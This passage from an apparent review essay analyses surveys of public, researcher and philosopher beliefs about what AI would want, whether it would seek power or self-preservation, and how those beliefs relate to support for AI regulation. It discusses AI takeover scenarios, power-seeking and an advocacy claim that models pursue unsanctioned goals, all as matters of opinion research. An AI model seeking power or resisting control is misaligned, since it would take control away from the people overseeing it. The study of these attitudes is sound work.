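Danger does emerge as a separate belief when the items mention it. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* divides attitudes towards ChatGPT into the four kinds named in its title. People who liked AI in general tended to see ChatGPT as a learning tool and an assistant. But among women in the Serbian sample, those who liked AI were also more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, so liking AI does not always mean thinking it harmless. The researchers suggest that people who like AI may know more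 about the technology, including its risks.

### Would a machine with feelings be more dangerous?

Some people told Rethink Priorities that AI was harmless because it had no emotions or consciousness. They were assuming that a machine needs feelings to be a threat. If many people assume this, they should expect a machine with feelings to be more dangerous than one without them.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tested this expectation in May 2024 with 825 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, and 582 AI researchers. They defined subjective experience as having a perspective of one's own, with sights, sounds, pleasures and pains. Respondents rated their agreement with statements comparing AI systems that have subjective experience with those that don't.

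The researchers scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with 0 for neither, and left out people who answered "I don't know". An average of +1 would mean people somewhat agreed.

| AI with subjective experience would be... | Group | Agreed | Disagreed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous to humanity | Public | 59% | 14% | +0.76 |
| More dangerous to humanity | AI researchers | 46% | 25% | +0.29 |
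| Able to behave more morally towards humanity | Public | 38% | 24% | +0.16 |
| Able to behave more morally towards humanity | AI researchers | 31% | 34% | −0.05 |

The public leaned clearly towards expecting more danger, and 31% strongly agreed. They leaned only slightly towards agreement on morality, and over a third either chose the middle answer or didn't know. AI researchers were less worried about danger than the public and were almost evenly split on morality.

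One statement is about how dangerous the machine would be, while the second is about what it would be *able* to do. Someone who thinks that only a being that can suffer could really understand cruelty might agree that the machine would be able to behave more morally, without expecting it to do so. The wording may therefore have made the second statement easier to accept, but people still agreed with it much less than with the first.

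Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask people why they thought a machine with feelings would be more dangerous. People may have thought it would fear death, resent its work or want power. They may have been thinking of films in which a computer becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Or they may have expected it to have mixed motives like a person's, which would make it harder to predict.

Another part of the survey suggests that people think an AI could have some dangerous abilities without having feelings. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need it to serve as a therapist and 61% to act as a fair judge, but only 33% to run a political campaign and 20% to accumulate vast wealth. Most people therefore seem to accept that an AI without feelings could run a campaign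 or become rich, but not that it could judge fairly. Such an AI would resemble Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

In the same survey, 85% of the public also agreed that a machine with feelings would have a responsibility to treat all other beings well. Far fewer thought it would be able to behave more morally than a machine without feelings, so respondents seem to have separated the duty to be good from the likelihood of being good, as we do with people.

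If people link danger to feelings, they may become more afraid as machines begin to seem capable of feeling. In 2024, the public's median estimate of the chance that some AI already had subjective experience was 5%. The estimate rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. But people could also become less afraid, because they may think a chatbot that seems to have feelings cares about them.

### How people rank their fears

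Few people who worry about AI mention a machine with bad motives. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. When that group was asked for their main reason, the most common answer was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships (27%), followed by its effect on accurate information (18%), people's ability to control it (17%), and its use for crime and other bad purposes (11%).

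The 17% who mentioned control are about 10% of all adults. People can fear losing control of AI without thinking that it wants to take control. The one answer Pew published from this group came from a man in his sixties, who wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." His complaint was about slow regulation, and someone could make the same complaint about a new chemical. Only 6% of adults thought the risks were low, which left Pew with too few answers to analyse their reasons.

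Respondents who choose from a list also tend to put other worries first. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, analysed how concerned 403 people in the United States were about 16 issues in October 2025. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence came 13th, though average concern about it was still above "somewhat concerned", as it was for every issue except the suffering of AI systems, which came last. Gradually handing decisions over to AI, which requires no hostile machine, came seventh.

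Anthropic (2026) found a similar order in a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% said they were worried about job losses and 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves. More people worried about criminals, terrorists or surveillance, where the dangerous motives are human, than about AI "going rogue".

There is less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users covered many more countries, and the interviewer let people raise any worry. The most common were that AI is unreliable (26.7%), threatens jobs and the economy (22.3%), and reduces human autonomy (21.9%). The autonomy category combines people who feared AI making decisions without oversight with people who feared becoming passive or having AI forced on them, so it doesn't measure how many expected a machine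 to seek power.

Some of the interviews reveal more than the categories do. A software engineer in South Korea said that "humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself", which is a worry people can have without any particular theory of what the smarter thing would want. An employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince a chatbot that it was wrong, and compared this to talking to "a person who wouldn't admit their mistake". Anthropic counted such complaints as concerns about reliability, but this employee was also describing the chatbot's character. People may use folk psychology to explain a machine's errors long before they use it to predict whether a superintelligence would kill them.

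Surveys can also give opposite impressions depending on how they ask about takeover and extinction. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans on Prolific for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Yet in an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, which also used Prolific, 59% of Americans agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The two results are compatible, because a person can want society to guard against a risk without worrying much about it.

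The news site PsyPost covered Guingrich and Graziano's study in March 2026 under the headline *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). The headline is in the present tense, but the answers were almost three years old. Guingrich and Graziano had also assigned one of two groups to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. Their results are better evidence of public opinion during ChatGPT's first year than of public opinion now.

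### Reasons as afterthoughts

Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Someone may dislike a warning because it sounds hysterical, then look for an objection and settle on the claim that computers only do what people program them to do. Students who liked a lecturer's appearance because he was friendly did not know that his friendliness was the reason, and people may know just as little about why they do or don't fear AI. An opinion can also have several causes, each strong enough on its own, in which case disproving a person's stated objection would not change their mind.

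The Clearer Thinking data fit this warning. People who were more concerned about one issue tended to be more concerned about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in the answers. If each fear depended mainly on its own theory, fear of superintelligence should have little to do with annoyance at low-quality AI articles. A general unease about AI would explain the pattern better. However, some of the correlation may arise because some people choose high numbers on any scale, and more specific beliefs could explain the other half of the variation.

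The same study included a small test of whether reasons affect concern. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read only a short definition of each issue. The other half also read a longer description, which for superintelligence included a version of instrumental convergence about a machine whose goal was to make as much money as possible. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

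This is some evidence that people's level of concern doesn't depend much on hearing the details. But the average covers all 16 issues, so it could hide a real effect of the argument about superintelligence. The description also mentioned that one person might use superintelligences to control the world, and that superintelligences might think much faster than humans. Even a clear increase in concern about superintelligence would not have shown which of these ideas caused it.

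Personality seems to matter too. Guingrich and Graziano found that agreeable people and people with better social lives tended to be more positive about AI's effects on society, while lonely and neurotic people tended to be more negative. Perhaps people who get on well with others expect to get on well with machines, which would be a kind of folk theory of motives, or perhaps they are more cheerful about everything. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and people would be unlikely to give either as a reason when answering an open-ended survey question.

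## What AI researchers and philosophers believe

AI researchers, like the public, disagree about what a future AI system would want, and knowing how AI systems work does not settle the question. Researchers have usually thought about AI for longer than members of the public who answer surveys. But few specialise in what goals a superintelligence would have, and many have never studied the arguments.

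### Tools and agents

Field ran a survey to find out why estimates of p(doom) differ so much among people with similar training. Field emailed it to 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning after their degree or had published a peer-reviewed paper, and about 10% took part. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. The fellowship paid for the survey, and most of the safety researchers who answered came from it.

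Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections. The table shows each group's average rating for the five statements whose answers were most closely related.

| Statement | Agreed | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
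|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
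| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other, and this second cluster is the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Those who held the first view tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. People who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8.

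These are clusters of beliefs, and the experts themselves may not fall into two camps. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people could hold an unusual mixture. The industry group leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will be tools without drives and that drives for self-preservation will emerge. Either its members disagreed with each other or some accepted both statements, which are hard to reconcile.

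Someone who accepts instrumental convergence might well reject the statement about self-preservation because it says a "drive" will "spontaneously emerge". This wording may be why the safety researchers, who were almost unanimous about the off switch, agreed only moderately with this statement. There were very few of them, though, probably seven, since each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths.

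One participant wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", and that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis takes its name from the same word, but the participant used the word to argue that an intelligent machine need not have a goal.

### Does knowing the argument change minds?

Field found that 63% of the experts had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Among those more familiar with the term, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with the term also tended to be less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation of −0.23).

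Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The data are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the research had never changed anyone's mind, because people who are already worried might be more likely to seek it out. If 16% of researchers who hold the tool view and 24% of the others had read about instrumental convergence, the tool view would be less common among those who knew the term, by about as much as Field found. The safety researchers knew the term from their work, which they may have chosen because they were worried.

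The gap of 12 percentage points could also easily be due to chance, because the more familiar group had only about 23 members if everyone answered. The correlation of −0.23 is less likely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinions about risk.

Another result suggests that the term "instrumental convergence" matters less than Field's explanation implies. Half the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, more than twice the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Many of them must have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from their own reasoning or from films.

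Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the case for concern, although one short passage is a weak substitute for knowing a subject. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past this point.

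### What philosophers' answers imply

Philosophers have studied the premises of the argument that a wiser machine would be kinder, but mostly without machines in mind. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has surveyed them about moral realism and moral internalism, the first and third premises in the version set out earlier. The forum post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* uses their answers to estimate how many would accept the orthogonality thesis, which the survey did not mention.

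The post uses the answers of philosophers who had made them public, leaving out anyone who chose "other" on a relevant question. It assumes that a philosopher rejects the orthogonality thesis if they accept realism, internalism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgements make claims that can be correct or incorrect. It counts everyone else as accepting the thesis, which puts acceptance at 66%.

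This calculation is unreliable in both directions. The 34% who accepted all three views may still think that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, because it might never discover the moral truth or might have motives stronger than its moral ones. The survey asked about neither possibility. A commenter on the post added that many philosophers probably had humans in mind when they answered the question about internalism. The commenter was inclined to accept both realism and internalism for humans while accepting the orthogonality thesis for AI.

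Some of the other 66% may reject the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality. Another commenter mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects it but does not seem to be a moral realist or an internalist. The author accepted several of these objections and guessed that the true figure could be between 50% and 80%.

The strongest form of the argument for the kind machine depends on both realism and internalism. If the philosophers in this sample were consistent, no more than about a third of them could accept it, and probably fewer do, because the argument has two more premises. The sample leaves out philosophers who kept their answers private or were undecided, and they might have answered differently.

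### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Surveys with thousands of participants give a better idea of how worried AI researchers are, but less information about what they think AI would want. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They answered questions about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

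Some respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Yet many were concerned about a problem raised by Stuart Russell, who warned that a very advanced AI would follow instructions literally even when people meant something else. Of those asked about it, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. Anyone who accepts instrumental convergence would expect a badly chosen goal to lead to power-seeking. Many researchers may instead see literal obedience and power-seeking as separate dangers, as they would if they thought of a faulty machine as a malfunctioning tool.

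Of the researchers surveyed, 55% said concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Estimates of extinction differed with the wording of the question. When asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. In another group, whose question named human inability to control AI as the cause, 51% did. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference raised the median from 5% to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. The difference may be due to chance, but people often find an outcome easier to believe when they're told how it would happen.

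Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. If worried people were more likely to answer, the survey would exaggerate concern. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers this objection in the *FAQ* (2025) from AI Impacts, the research group that runs it. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Those who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%.

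That last result makes it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the median. But we still don't know what the other 85% would have said, since a researcher who finds the subject silly may ignore any survey about the future of AI. The choice of venues also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

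*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, gives a very different impression. It draws on answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had written AI papers. Asked what worried them most, 10.6% described malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and only 3.4% existential risk. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", such as HAL, but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another had no worries about AI because "it's just a software".

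The 3.4% for existential risk is compatible with the earlier median of 5%, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction may still worry most about criminals who are using it now. The figure also depends on how the answers were sorted, since worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) have separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category.

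O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who opened the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. They offered no payment and acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. They criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to forecast catastrophes, while Grace considers their methods weaker in most relevant ways. Both surveys are old for a field that changes so quickly, and neither included a direct question about whether future AI would have goals of its own.

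Not everyone who works on preventing an AI catastrophe accepts the agent view. A researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control to serve its goals, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, since the interviews did not all cover the same topics. Everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was available. A different selection could have made the takeover story look either more or less popular.

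### Experts and the public

Some of these differences are clearer when experts and the public judge the same statements. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, with 1,100 people in Germany. Both groups judged 71 short statements about what AI would be or do in ten years. The table gives each group's average likelihood ratings for the statements closest to the folk models, on a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely).

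| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| acts according to moral concepts | +11 | −32 |
| has a sense of responsibility | −30 | −41 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

On average, experts rated the statements as more likely than the public did, so their doubts about hostile or uncontrollable AI don't come from low expectations of the technology. They were also much more inclined to expect moral behaviour. But an AI could act according to moral concepts because its developers gave it rules, without caring about anyone. Both groups doubted that AI would have a sense of responsibility, which is closer to moral motivation.

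The public tended to expect a loss of control over AI, but tended not to expect AI to see humans as a threat. This fits the American survey answers in which people worried about controlling AI but did not describe a machine that wanted power. The public also rated an AI that acts morally slightly negatively overall (−14), while experts rated it clearly positively (+46). People may have wondered whose morality it would follow, or disliked the idea of a machine making moral judgements at all.

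Quick reactions to short statements can produce odd results. Experts rated an AI that destroys humanity as less risky (31) than one that writes news independently (70). They probably did so because they thought extinction very unlikely, in which case the risk ratings combine how bad an outcome would be with how probable it is. The researchers circulated the survey to experts through their own scientific networks, so these experts may share more opinions than AI researchers in general do.

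The public was also more pessimistic in a second comparison, by O’Donovan and colleagues, in which 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. From a list of harms, both groups nevertheless most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime, none of which requires a machine with motives of its own.

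## Beliefs about motives and support for AI policy

Two people can disagree about what a superintelligence would want and still support the same law. Someone who expects machines to seize power may want the law to require safety tests, and so may someone who thinks machines want nothing but fears that criminals will misuse them. Beliefs about motives should matter more for policies aimed at the machine itself, such as a ban on building superintelligence. In Field's survey of experts, those who held the tool view tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner, which is consistent with this. To find out whether the pattern holds for the public, researchers have to ask the same people about the machine's motives, the danger and the policy.

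### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has come close to doing this with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves. In November and December 2021, 1,232 people took the survey, and 1,169 others answered the same questions in April and May 2023. From May to July 2023, another 1,099 people answered a supplementary set of questions with more emphasis on risk and safety.

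The survey drew each sample from commercial panels, matched it to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, and weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. Nobody took part twice, so the survey can show that public opinion changed but not which people changed their minds.

| Question in the main survey | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI thinks analytically (0 to 100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
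| AI is rational (0 to 100) | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| AI experiences emotions (0 to 100) | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| AI has feelings (0 to 100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| AI may harm future generations (agreed) | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| AI may harm people in the USA (agreed) | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| AI may harm me personally (agreed) | 50.7% | 58.7% |

All seven figures rose by more than chance would explain, but none of them concerns what an AI would want. The supplement is more relevant because its participants rated how far current language models had the capacity for 14 things, some of which resemble motives. On the same scale from 0 to 100, the average was 51 for being friendly with humans, 46 for maintaining goals that are safe for humans, 44 for seeking power, 43 for having their own motivations and 42 for deciding their own goals. Participants therefore rated the capacity for friendliness slightly higher than the capacity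 for seeking power. But a capacity to seek power isn't the same as a wish for it, and a rating of ChatGPT in 2023 may have little to do with what someone expects of a superintelligence.

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, used factor analysis to see which of these ratings went together. People who thought language models were rational also tended to think they were friendly and had safe goals. Ratings of whether the models seek power, have their own motivations and decide their own goals formed a separate group. The first group resembles the inference from intelligence to goodness, and the second resembles the belief that an independent machine would want to rule. The first group could also reflect a halo effect among people who liked ChatGPT.

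In the supplement, 63% supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development. These percentages exclude people who had no opinion.

The survey setting may also have raised support. A ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can suffer or be happy, had 62% support in the main 2023 survey and 70% in the supplement only weeks later. Support for bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids was also about five points higher in the supplement. People answering many questions about risk may be more willing to support bans. If so, support for banning smarter-than-human AI might have been between 55% and 58% if the main survey had included that question.

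Support for a six-month pause on some AI development varied little with the argument included in the question. It was 69% when the question mentioned technology leaders who feared "profound risks", and 66% when it mentioned critics who expected "enormous social and economic benefits" from continuing. People who answered both versions may have given similar answers to be consistent.

### What went with support for bans

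Bullock and colleagues used the supplement to examine which attitudes predicted support for two kinds of policy: slowing AI development through public campaigns and regulation, and banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Each number in the table is the predicted change in support, in standard deviations, when an attitude or characteristic rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same.

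| Predictor | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Being older | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Being female | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Conservative political views | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The two figures for political views could easily be due to chance, as could the one for trust in companies and bans. Perceived risk and support for bans both had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who rated the risk 1.6 points higher than another person would therefore tend to score about one point higher on support for bans. Age, income and other background characteristics explained only 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised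 it to 46%.

Perceived risk may have predicted support for bans so strongly partly because some people tend to agree with whatever they read in a survey. Agreement meant danger in all four risk statements and support in all three ban statements, so these people would strengthen the link even if they had thought little about either. There is a small sign of this in the supplement. Participants averaged 4.9 out of 7 on supporting regulation that slows AI down and 3.4 on opposing it, but perfectly consistent answers would have put the second average at 3.1. The measure of support for slowing AI down included the opposing statement, which limits the problem, and perceived risk predicted that measure less well than it predicted support for bans.

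Support for bans was much more weakly related to seeing a mind in AI than to feeling threatened by it. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the two main survey waves, with 2,401 people. Those who saw more mind in AI were slightly less supportive of bans (a correlation of −0.12), while feeling threatened correlated with support at 0.47. Perceived mind and perceived threat both rose between 2021 and 2023, even though people who saw more mind in AI tended to feel slightly less threatened (−0.15). The bans covered sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids, not superintelligence.

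This measure of mind combined reasoning with feelings and left out motives. In the supplement, people who saw more mind in language models also felt less threatened, but the measure of mind used there averaged friendliness with power-seeking. That average could hide more fear among people who saw the models as power-seeking and less among people who saw them as friendly. Pauketat and colleagues left the connection between fear and a machine's self-direction to future research.

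### From belief to danger to policy

If beliefs about motives affect policy by changing how much danger people see, perceived danger is what statisticians call a mediator. Let *a* be the change in perceived danger when the belief becomes one unit stronger, and *b* the change in support for a policy when perceived danger rises by one unit and the belief stays the same. The part of the belief's effect that passes through danger is their product:

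indirect effect = a × b

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.25. If *a* is only 0.1, the indirect effect drops to 0.05, even though perceived danger is as strongly related to support for the policy as before.

In the AIMS correlations for perceived mind, for example, *a* is −0.15 and *b* is about 0.46, slightly less than the raw correlation because it holds perceived mind constant. The product is −0.07, so a person who saw one standard deviation more mind in AI would score about 0.12 points lower on support for bans by this route, on a scale from 1 to 7. Even if fear were the main reason people want bans, this effect would be tiny because perceived mind is only weakly related to fear. The first link was often weak in Myers and Everett's vignettes too, since people thought a more intelligent AI was more moral but not always less dangerous.

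A belief can also have two opposite effects on support for regulation that cancel out. People who become convinced that AI is only a tool may worry less about a takeover but more about the criminals and governments who own it, and so support regulation as much as before. A survey would then find no overall connection between the belief and support for regulation, even though the belief had changed what people feared. Researchers would be more likely to detect the effect if they asked about policies that only one of these worries would justify, such as requiring every advanced system to have an off switch it cannot disable.

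None of these surveys measures every step from beliefs about a superintelligence's motives to support for policy. The analysis by Bullock and colleagues comes closest, but it starts with trust and perceived risk. In the supplement they used, the people who rated the risk and the bans also rated how far language models seek power and decide their own goals. The data are public, so someone could add those ratings to the analysis. The result would apply to beliefs about the chatbots of 2023, but those ratings are still closer to the question than a general measure of mind.

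### Which came first

Even a survey that measured belief in power-seeking machines, perceived danger, and support for a ban together could not settle their causal order. Suppose the belief correlates with perceived danger at 0.3, perceived danger with support at 0.5, and the belief with support at 0.15. We would expect these correlations if the belief made people afraid and the fear made them want a ban, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

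But the same three numbers would appear if fear or support came first. A translator who loses work to AI might become afraid of it, and then find both the takeover story and the ban more convincing. A voter might back a ban because a politician they admire does, then come to think AI must be dangerous and adopt the takeover story as a reason. Real data are messier, but researchers couldn't distinguish these people even with a better correlation.

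Pauketat and colleagues suggest their result could mean that seeing a mind in language models makes people less wary, or that being wary makes people less willing to see one. Bullock and colleagues likewise say they could not test causes, and they call for experiments.

An experiment using a vignette about a power-seeking superintelligence could show whether believing in such a motive makes people see more danger. The link between perceived danger and policy support would still be a correlation, because the researchers would not have assigned people their level of fear. The vignette might also make people angry at the companies that build such machines, and that anger might be why they want a ban. To measure the effect of perceived danger on policy support, researchers would have to change perceived danger separately, without changing opinions of the companies.

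### Polls in late 2026

Americans seem to have become more worried about AI since 2023, though by less than some figures suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 49% in the AIMS supplement. But 19% of AIMS participants chose "not sure", while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided, as 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among AIMS participants who gave a definite answer, 60% thought the pace was too fast.

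Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expect AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% thought the opposite, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

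In one poll, 52% of adults worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Even if all of the 33% were among these supporters, another 53% of adults wanted the standards without considering autonomous AI the greater danger. Support this broad can't depend on everyone fearing the AI's own motives.

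A forced choice hides people who fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a CNN poll reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence. That result would be surprising if many people were confident that a wise machine would be kind.

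Polls like these rarely include a question about what an AI would want. The question about models acting on their own comes fairly close, but a model could act on its own for many reasons. Campaigners do talk about motives. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the American advocacy group AIPI, includes among the arguments for regulation that the most advanced models "already pursue goals their operators did not set". Pollsters could ask voters whether they believe this and compare the policies that believers and disbelievers want.

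Voters who think AI is dangerous also seem little more likely to rank it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. These figures imply that about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a gap that rounding could explain.

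### Other reasons to want regulation

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which called for a pause on AI development in 2023, asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. In the AIMS supplement, trust in companies predicted less support for bans, but the association disappeared when Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. Perhaps distrust makes people see more danger. Someone may think AI is dangerous because they think its makers are reckless, without having any view of what the AI would want.

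Evidence is mixed on whether distrust of government reduces support for AI regulation. In the raw AIMS data, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they also tended to trust companies and AI itself. Government trust predicted more support only after controlling for those other kinds of trust. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many people apparently want regulation even though they expect the government to do it badly.

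Present harms are another plausible reason for supporting AI policy. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The AIMS statements about danger don't separate these concerns, since someone who had lost a job to AI could truthfully agree that it may be harmful "to me personally". Only one of the four risk statements mentioned extinction, and it had the lowest average, 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. Focus groups have backed regulation regardless of their views on catastrophe, which also suggests that other worries would be enough for people to support it.

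General attitudes to technology could produce many of the same correlations. A person who enjoys new gadgets may rate AI as rational, friendly and safe, and see no need for new laws, without having any theory of machine motives. Opinions about AI do seem to move together. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive, and that young adults had become more sceptical about its overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI technologies but not for attitudes to technology more broadly.

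Party matters more for some opinions about AI than for others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious in September 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center finds the relative lack of polarisation on AI striking, given how divided Americans are on almost everything else.

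Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports party differences in confidence that AI will act in the public interest, which is close to a belief about motives. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had this confidence. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Many probably answered according to who was in the White House, since the parties are unlikely to have swapped theories of AI's motives in under two years. The swap also had little effect on policy views. Although Republicans were now more confident in AI, 57% of them wanted it strictly regulated, compared with 62% of Democrats. At least 13% of Republicans must have both expected AI to act in the public interest and wanted strict rules for it.

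## Attempts to change people's minds

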